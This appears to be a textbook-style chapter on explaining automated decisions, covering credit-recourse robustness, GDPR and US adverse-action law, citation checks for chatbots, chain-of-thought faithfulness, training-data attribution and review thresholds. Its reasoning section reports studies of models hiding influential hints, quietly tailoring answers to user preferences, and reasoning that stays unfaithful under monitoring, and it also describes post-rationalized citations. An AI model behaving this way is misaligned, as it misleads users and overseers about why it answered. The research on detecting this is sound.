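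The bank can test its advice by following the people who took it. If the model predicts an average default risk of 10% from their new files but 25% of them default, the advice lowered their predicted risk more than their actual risk. Training the next model on these borrowers could weaken the link between low card balances and repayment, and the bank might refuse later applicants who followed the same advice.

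### Advice that expires

Sound advice may fail if the bank retrains its model before the applicant returns. Suppose she pays off exactly $4,000 and reaches a score of 20. If the new model gives income a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.50, her score is 19.5 and the bank refuses her again. Paying off another $250 would have protected her against this change.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often such advice still works after the model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, generated recommendations with eight methods, and tested those recommendations on 200 altered versions of each network. The alterations included retraining on resampled data, starting from different random weights, changing the architecture and making small changes to the parameters. The table gives the results for HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit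 records. Distance is the average change per feature, in MADs.

| Method | Protection against model changes | Advice still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | None | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| RBR | Considers the worst of several shifted data distributions | 66.8% | 0.487 |
| Nearest neighbour | None | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| ROAR-LIME | Considers the worst change to a local linear model | 92.7% | 0.477 |
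| APΔS | Tests random small changes to the network's parameters | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | Tests the advice on 32 retrained networks | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | Checks every parameter change within a small limit | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced setting | Adds noise to the altered file and requires stable approval | 100.0% | 0.959 |

None of the eight kinds of alteration changed more than 5% of the networks' test predictions on average, yet almost half of the Wachter recommendations failed. A likely reason is that a minimal change leaves the person right at the decision boundary, where a small shift can reverse the outcome.

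On HELOC, the most reliable methods required about twice as much change as Wachter's. APΔS seems to avoid these larger changes, but its success depended on the data and how the model was altered. On a breast cancer dataset, only 58.5% of its recommendations remained valid overall, and 11% did when the network was retrained from different random weights. Its guarantee covers small parameter changes, the type of alteration that changed the fewest predictions. More than 99% of RobX's recommendations remained valid for every dataset and type of alteration.

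The survival rates count only recommendations that worked on the original network. For ROAR-LIME, 7% of the HELOC recommendations and 27% of those for a wine dataset failed on the original network. Kostrzewa and Zięba didn't exclude features that people can't change, so realistic advice might require larger changes or be unavailable.

### Equally good models, different advice

Two models can both lead a bank to refuse a borrower but differ in what she would have to change to be approved. In the earlier table of 1,000 loans, Models A and B both give a 40% risk to a borrower with missed payments and high debts. She would need a clean payment record under Model A and low debts under Model B. If she reduces her debts and the bank then switches from Model B to Model A, her predicted risk is still 40%.

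*ElliCE* (2026) looks for changes that would alter the decision across a whole region of nearly equally accurate models. A developer can run a simpler check by retraining the model on 100 resampled datasets, keeping the versions with similar accuracy, and counting how many would approve the altered file.

Making advice more robust can also make it less fair. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. More robust advice tended to move people towards regions where most cases are approved, and these regions often reflect the behaviour of the majority. On most of the datasets with demographic information, it also widened the gap between groups in the burden of refusal, which combines how often a group is refused with how much its members have to change to be approved.

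They propose that the lender share the work. If a borrower's altered file has a probability $p$ of approval under a randomly chosen good model, and the lender trains $k$ such models independently, the probability that at least one approves it is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

With ten models, a borrower with $p = 50\%$ has a 99.9% chance that at least one would keep the advice valid. With $p = 5\%$, the chance is 40%. But the formula considers one borrower at a time, and the lender must use the same model for everyone. Ganesh and colleagues therefore chose the model that kept the most past recommendations valid. This helped most when about half of the advice would otherwise have remained valid, but some advice often still became invalid. The benefit also doesn't carry over to other lenders.

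### What would make the model sure

A program can also search for a change that would make a prediction less uncertain. *Getting a CLUE* (2020) introduced this method, called Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations. It uses a second model, trained to generate realistic cases, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a complete case $g(z)$. The program adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$H\bigl(y \mid g(z)\bigr) + d\bigl(g(z),x\bigr),$$

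where $H$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, such as its entropy, and $d$ is the distance from the original case. Searching through $z$ instead of changing the features directly makes an impossible case less likely.

Models A and B again form the ensemble for the applicant with a clean record and high debts. Both models would predict a 10% risk if her debts were low, and a 40% risk if she had missed payments. Either change would remove the epistemic uncertainty, because the models would agree. But total entropy would fall from 0.81 to 0.47 bits with low debts and rise to 0.97 bits with missed payments, so the explanation depends on which uncertainty measure is used.

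Missing payments would be bad advice, but the result still shows a loan officer where the models disagree. In a user study, people predicted a model's behaviour better after seeing CLUE's explanations. *δ-CLUE* (2021) finds several different changes within a chosen distance, since one uncertain case can have more than one explanation. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a way to summarise the changes for groups of uncertain cases. With any of these methods, a change that makes the model more certain can leave it confident in a wrong prediction.

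### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), which concerned the customer refused a phone contract in Austria. The scoring company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court had already found this explanation insufficient.

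The Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the customer understand which of her data the company used and how. The court said that a complex formula isn't sufficient, and neither is a detailed description of every step. It added that, for this kind of profiling, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

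This strongly supports using counterfactuals, but one alone may not be enough. An applicant told only "You would have been approved with $16,000 more income" wouldn't learn that the bank also used card balances and credit history. A safer answer would list the data used, explain their role and give one or more counterfactuals. An attribution could be part of that explanation, but the court didn't say whether a list of Shapley values would be enough. The duty can also apply to a company that only supplies scores. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held in 2023 that automated scoring counts as a decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

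Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems. According to Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system must describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are classed as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 can apply when a person makes the final decision, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

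It is less clear whether the right in Article 86 already applies. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the AI Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026. The amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to systems such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right already applies, but the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply. A lender can avoid this dispute by being ready to explain its decisions now.

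An attribution could identify the main elements of a decision, and a counterfactual could show how one of them affected the result. Neither would fully describe the system's role, because neither shows whether a loan officer reviewed the score or simply accepted it. It is unsettled whether the two, combined with a full description of that role, would satisfy Article 86.

### What US law requires

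In the United States, lenders must give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they cannot just report that an applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score (copy of the rule on BankersOnline). For a completed application, the notice is due within 30 days and must include the reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

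The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how this duty applies to complex models. HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders' use of A.I* reported the bureau's position that lenders must give accurate reasons even when an algorithm makes them hard to identify. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the regulation still requires specific reasons, so lenders using AI are not exempt. The bureau also amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, not the reasons for refusal.

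Attributions fit this duty better than counterfactuals. The CFPB's official commentary accepts methods that compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who narrowly passed. Suppose the borrowers who narrowly passed the bank's test on average earn $56,000, owe $7,000 and have a six-year credit history. Compared with them, the applicant loses 4 points for her card balance, 3 for her income and 1 for her credit history, so the principal reason is her card balance. A lender that took its reasons from the scaled counterfactual, in which she earns more, could wrongly cite her income instead.

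The comparison is simple for a score that adds up points. With a neural network, the lender also has to choose an attribution method and decide how to treat correlated features, and it is unsettled which choices would count as substantially similar to the accepted methods. The lender can still add a counterfactual as advice if it also states the principal reasons.

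## Justifying a language model's answer

A lender can work out the principal reasons for refusing credit from a fixed list of features. A chatbot has no such list, because its answer may draw on the question, documents found by a search, and anything in its training text. Someone who asks for a justification may want evidence that the answer is true or an account of what produced it, and a response can provide either one without the other.

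*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a retrieved document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, but the model may have recalled the answer from training and then picked a document that agreed with it. The paper calls this *post-rationalization*. It does no harm to a reader who only wants to know the capital, but it matters to a company that corrects an error in its own documents, because the company's chatbot may keep giving the old answer from memory.

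Suppose a chatbot gives 3 July as Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and adds that it had no record of his birthday and picked a date. If that is what happened, the explanation is faithful, but the date is wrong and unsupported.

### Checking whether a source supports a claim

Chatbots add citations in three main ways. Some write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. Others read retrieved documents, write an answer without citations, and then search again for sources to cite. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations added afterwards cannot reflect how the model produced the answer. In the third design, the model writes the citation markers along with the answer, and these may or may not reflect what it used.

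*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. For example, a study could support a claim about a drug but be no use to a patient outside the age group it covered.

A program can easily check whether a web page exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten commercial systems gave in answer to research questions. Between 5% and 18% of a system's links didn't work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and the researchers counted these as invented. They call the figures lower bounds, but some could be too high, because a real page that had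 since disappeared and was never archived would also count as invented. The "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches many times and writes long reports with an average of 113 links each, had the highest rates.

Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a link-checking tool and let them revise their answers, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

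Many working links lead to pages that don't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked this sentence by sentence for 14 models. Their program splits a report into sentences and pairs each one with its citation, applying a citation to any uncited sentences that lead up to it. It then downloads the cited page, and a language model judges whether the page covers the same topic and whether it supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A fact that the page doesn't mention counts as unsupported. The table shows results for six of the models.

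| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload. Part of the drop could also come from their pairing rule, if longer reports have more uncited sentences before each citation. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an earlier audit that used a different method, found a similar range, with citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across systems.

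These percentages depend heavily on the checking procedure. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a checker that reads only the beginning of each source reports several times more unsupported citations than there are. A checker can also miss most of the real errors: at one threshold, it caught 90% of wrong citations when the wrong passage was an easy one from the same paper, but only 37% of the harder cases that people had labelled as unsupported. A conformal guarantee calibrated on the easy cases would therefore greatly overstate the checker's reliability on the harder ones.

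Whether a model's citations can be verified also depends on the type of source. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* reports that, in one test of GPT-5 on a clinical examination, about 62% of its citations to journal articles could be fully verified, compared with 36% of its citations to books.

### Testing whether the answer depended on the source

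To find out whether a model needed a passage, a developer can remove it and see whether the model would still give the same answer. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn this into two scores. Let $r$ be a statement in the answer, $C$ all the text supplied to the model, and $E$ the sentences that the statement cites. Then

$$\text{drop} = \ln p(r \mid C) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C).$$

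A large drop means the model needed the cited sentences. A hold near zero or above means those sentences were enough on their own. Suppose a model gives "The museum closes on Mondays" a probability of 60% with all the documents, 5% without the cited sentence and 50% with that sentence alone. The drop is ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48 and the hold is ln(0.50/0.60) = −0.18, so the model depended on the citation. For "Berlin", the probability might be 98% with the cited document and 97% without it. The drop is only 0.01, even though the citation is correct.

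A small drop after removing a document doesn't prove that the model ignored it. If two documents name the same capital, the model can still get the answer from one after the other is removed. The model might also have read the answer in the document but been able to recall it without the document. The test measures whether the answer would have changed, which is not quite the same as whether the model used the document.

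*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deals with part of this problem by removing sentences at random. It keeps each sentence with a 50% chance, measures the probability of the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear model to the log-odds, much as LIME does for the words of an email, and each sentence's coefficient is its attribution. If two sentences state the same fact, each still gets about half the credit, because the other is missing from half of the trials. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the method needs few trials. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

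This method can also find the source of a mistake. Suppose a document states that a museum closes on Mondays in winter, and a chatbot reports that it closes every Monday. A check for support would find none, while ContextCite would point to the sentence the chatbot misread.

The sentences a model's answer depends on often also support it. Chuang and colleagues added the drop to the hold, used the total to choose among up to ten possible citations for each statement, and trained a model on the choices. The average F1 score rose from 73.8 to 79.1. This score combines how fully the cited sentences support a statement with how many of them are relevant, as judged by GPT-4o. ContextCite, applied to an ordinary model of similar size, scored 64.3 with 32 trials and 68.9 with 256.

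Another test adds text instead of removing it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

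Across four sets of questions, between 2.9% and 14.8% of citations moved in this way. Three versions of the model trained to search, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had reported rates of up to 57% with a much larger model, but they had no control to show how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Without such a control, Khan and Bhuyan found a rate of 79–90% in one version of the test, but only because the model had already cited the passage for another sentence.

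A citation that moves to the altered passage shows that the model can choose its citations by matching words, but not which passage, if any, produced the answer. The altered passage also contains part of the claim, so citing it is careless but has some basis.

### Asking the model how it reached the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can leave out things that influenced the answer, though users can easily mistake it for a record of how the model decided. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models began to favour (A) on new questions and justified their wrong answers with plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. The largest fall in accuracy, about 36 percentage points, came in another experiment, where the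 prompt suggested a wrong answer.

Later studies use a similar design. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. If 40 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

That was the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

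Differences between such studies can come partly from the scoring. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A less worrying explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

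Mentioning a hint is also different from admitting to having followed it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 models for opinions, for example on a county's vote about resettling refugees, and supplied clues to what the user would like to hear. They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. If an answer follows the clue with probability $F$, and the reasoning records the decision in a share $V$ of those cases, the share of all answers that follow it without any record is

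$$U = F(1 - V).$$

With $F = 50\%$ and $V = 60\%$, the model quietly tailors 20% of its answers.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue arrived through a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history instead of reading a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 7 points. A second automated judge gave higher rates for every model but confirmed the main findings. The reasoning of an assistant with access to a person's files may therefore reveal the least about why it agreed with her.

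Hint tests detect only influences that researchers plant, and even a complete list of influences wouldn't show that the reasoning produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that how often the answer changed varied greatly between tasks. Other researchers plant nothing and look for contradictions between a model's answers. A model might argue that the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, then argue just as fluently that the Elbe is longer when the question is reversed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses such contradictions and finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but not entirely so.

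Incomplete reasoning can still be useful, since a wrong figure in it is a good reason to distrust the answer. But its reliability can change from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less dependable for monitoring. Outsiders also find it hard to compare companies, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

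### Looking for the training text behind an answer

If a model recalled "Berlin" from training, the documents it learned from are somewhere in its training corpus. *Influence functions* estimate how the answer would change if one of those documents had counted slightly more in training. For a training document $z$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$,

$$\text{influence}(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \ln p(a \mid q)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

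Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $L(z)$ is the training loss on the document, and $H$ is the curvature of the average loss over all the training data. The last two terms estimate how giving the document more weight would move the parameters, and the first term converts that movement into a change in the log-probability of the answer. To estimate the effect of deleting the document, one divides the influence by the number of training documents and reverses the sign.

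The same calculation works for a model that predicts the average of ten numbers. If the average is 50 and one of the numbers is 90, the influence of the 90 is 90 − 50 = 40. Deleting the 90 should lower the prediction by about 40/10 = 4, to 46. Recomputing the average without it gives about 45.6.

Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic extended them in 2023 to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. At that size, Grosse's team had to approximate $H$, and they searched only part of the corpus because calculating a gradient for every document would take too much computation. The formula also describes a small change near the finished model, so actually retraining a large network without the document could give a different result.

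Text matching is much faster. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a system for the Allen Institute for AI's open models that searches trillions of training tokens in seconds for passages that match an output word for word. It uses a sorted index of the corpus to find the longest exact matches, then ranks the documents that contain them (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026).

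A document that matches a model's answer did not necessarily cause it. The words "was born on 3 July" probably appear in the biographies of thousands of other people, none of which would show where a chatbot got Kalai's birthday. Even when the document is about the right person, the model may have learned the fact from other pages and would have given the same answer without this one.

The absence of a match proves equally little, because exact matching, like Zhang and colleagues' counts, misses facts that are worded differently. In code, renaming variables is enough to break up a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* found that, with renamed variables, OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens but poorly on fragments longer than 15, which usually contained several renamed variables.

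Influence functions address what caused an answer, but they can miss a cause that is spread across many training documents. If ten thousand pages name Berlin as Germany's capital, deleting any one of them barely changes the model's answer, so each has an influence near zero, even though the model learned the answer from them collectively.

### Tracing the computation inside the model

An *attribution graph* shows the steps inside a model between a prompt and its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model's internal units are hard to interpret individually, so the researchers trained a *replacement model* built from *features*, patterns of activity that people can often label with a concept such as "basketball". For each prompt, they recorded which features were active and calculated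 how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. They removed the weak connections, grouped similar features, and tested their account by switching features on or off in the original model.

One of their examples concerns how the model decides whether to answer a question about a person. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. The graphs suggest that the model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active unless features that respond to familiar names, such as Michael Jordan's, suppress them. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

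The same mechanism may explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's recognition of his name suppressed the default refusal, even though it hadn't learned enough about his papers to answer correctly. The experiment with Batkin supports this explanation, which is more specific than any the model could reliably give about itself.

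The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The replacement model also leaves out part of the computation. It takes as given which earlier words the attention layers focus on, and it needs correction terms for activity that the features fail to reproduce. In a companion study of a smaller model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time without such corrections.

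### What each method establishes and costs

| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking citations | Whether a source supports each claim and, by removing text, whether the answer depended on it | The answer and its sources, plus token probabilities for removal tests | One download and one judgement per claim, plus between two and a few hundred short model runs for removal tests |
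| Reading the model's reasoning | What the model reports having considered | The full reasoning, which some companies hide or summarise | Almost none to read, and at least one more run to test it with a hint |
| Tracing training text | That the same words were in the corpus (matching), or the estimated effect of one document (influence functions) | The training corpus, plus the model's weights for influence functions | Seconds for matching, and heavy computation for influence functions |
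| Drawing an attribution graph | A partial account of the mechanism, which experiments can test | The model's weights and a trained replacement model | Up to several hours of expert work, even for a short prompt |

Of the four methods, only the citation check gives direct evidence of whether an answer is true and can be carried out by an ordinary user on most commercial chatbots. The other three are more useful to a developer who already knows that an answer is wrong and wants to find out why. An attribution graph is hard to justify for a single wrong birthday, but it could be worthwhile if the model keeps giving false facts about people whose names it only partly recognises.

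## Acting on explanations and confidence

Checking a chatbot's citations takes time, and so does reviewing a loan by hand, so a company has to decide which outputs are worth the effort. Suppose an error costs 500 and a review costs 20. If the system's confidence in an output is $p$, leaving it unreviewed costs $500(1-p)$ on average. A review is cheaper when

$$500(1-p) > 20, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 0.96 .$$

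The company should therefore refer every case with confidence below 96% to a person. A case at 90% has an expected loss of 50, while one at 99% has an expected loss of 5.

The rule fails if the confidence is wrong. Suppose a system states 98% confidence but is right 82% of the time, much like GPT-5.6 Sol in Sánchez's test. The company expects to lose 10 per case, so it skips the review, but it loses 90 per case on average. Over 1,000 cases it loses 90,000, when reviewing all of them would have cost 20,000.

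The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share $r$, the cut-off becomes $1 - 20/(500r)$, which is 92% when they catch half. It falls further if they sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones.

### Choosing the cut-off from test cases

A developer can also set the cut-off directly from labelled test cases. For each possible confidence cut-off, she calculates the share of cases the system would answer without review and the error rate among those answers. Plotting the error rate against the share answered gives a *risk–coverage curve*. "Coverage" here means the share of cases answered, not how often a prediction set contains the true answer.

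The table shows five points on such a curve for 1,000 invented cases, with the same costs as before and reviewers who catch every error.

| Answered without review | Errors among them | Error rate | Error rate in the last group added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 20,000 |
| 400 most confident | 4 | 1.0% | 1% | 14,000 |
| 600 most confident | 10 | 1.7% | 3% | 13,000 |
| 800 most confident | 26 | 3.3% | 8% | 17,000 |
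| All 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 27% | 40,000 |

The cheapest of these options is to answer 600 cases and refer 400. Answering 800 keeps the overall error rate below 4%, but the last 200 cases have an error rate of 8%, so answering each of them costs 40 in errors on average and saves only 20 in review. The developer should therefore look at the error rate of the cases she is about to add, not the overall rate. She also needs enough of these cases to estimate their error rate precisely, since six errors in 200 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

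This method needs only a good ranking, so it can work even if every confidence is too high. With a poor ranking, reaching a low error rate means discarding many valid answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that the AUROC of language models' confidence on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. If the confidences of valid and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, keeping half of the valid answers in this example requires an AUROC of about 0.84. At an AUROC of 0.75, only about 15% would remain.

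### Do explanations help the person who decides?

A referral is useful only if the reviewer improves on the model's answer. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation did better than people who had no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who saw the prediction alone (7,706 participants). Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation (attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

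*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter standard. It re-analysed 74 studies to see when a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the pair scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better partner, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.11 below. With both explanations and feedback, the pair scored 0.30 above, but the interval ran from 0.18 below to 0.48 above.

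The feedback result is promising but far from settled. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If it holds, it would matter a great deal to lenders, because a loan officer may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults. A bank could let loan officers practise on old loans and show them the outcome after each one.

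An earlier experiment suggests that feedback doesn't always make explanations useful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law-school entrance test. About 100 people completed each version of each task, and they were told after each case whether they were right. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words explaining the answer reached 88%. Adding explanations gave no significant benefit on any of the three tasks.

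Specialists may not gain much from explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% when working alone, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant.

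### Why explanations make wrong answers more acceptable

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 times in 100. A user accepts 75% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves her with the right one, so she gets 60 + 10 = 70 questions right. Now an explanation makes her 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. She gets 68 + 8 = 76 right, although she is no better at spotting errors. If the model is right only 30 times in 100, the same explanation lowers her score from 57.5 to 53.5. In general, if the explanation raises acceptance by $\Delta$ and the model's accuracy is $a$, her accuracy changes by

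$$\Delta a - \Delta(1-a) = \Delta(2a-1) .$$

A trial with an accurate model can therefore show a benefit that comes entirely from greater acceptance of the model's advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explained advice, but the study included only cases where the advice was correct, so it could not show what happens when it is wrong.

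Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how standard and deliberately biased AI models affect clinicians' diagnoses. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw the biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not reduce the drop.

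One reason is that an explanation of a wrong output can look just like an explanation of a right one. Model B's attribution, "high debts: 18 points", is the same for a borrower who later defaults and for one who repays. A reader can spot an error from the attribution only by knowing something that conflicts with it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions with neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive LLM explanations. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral or mildly persuasive explanations, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions.

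Explanations have helped when people could spot the model's mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' book-review task, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, but they lowered it in such cases on the other two tasks. Most people working alone had judged those book reviews correctly, so the AI's errors were probably easy to notice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations also helped people reading radiology reports when both they and the AI were wrong at first. Seeing the explanation of the AI's wrong prediction moved their judgement towards the correct answer, perhaps because it led them to reconsider their own reasoning.

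An explanation can also make an answer quicker to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people solving difficult mazes followed wrong AI suggestions less often when an explanation made the suggestion easy to verify. Quicker checking lowers the cost of a review in the decision rule. If a chatbot quotes the sentence that supports its claim, and checking it costs 2 instead of 20, the cut-off rises from 96% to 99.6% and it becomes worthwhile for the company to check many more answers.

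### Numbers, words, sets, ranges and refusals

A percentage lets the reader apply the decision rule, and people respond to it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some participants also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. They switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Sending these reviewers the low-confidence cases would have cost money without reducing errors. A follow-up with Shapley values found no benefit, but it had only nine participants.

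Words are easier to fit into a chatbot's answer, but they need to reflect the model's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied 301 people who read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

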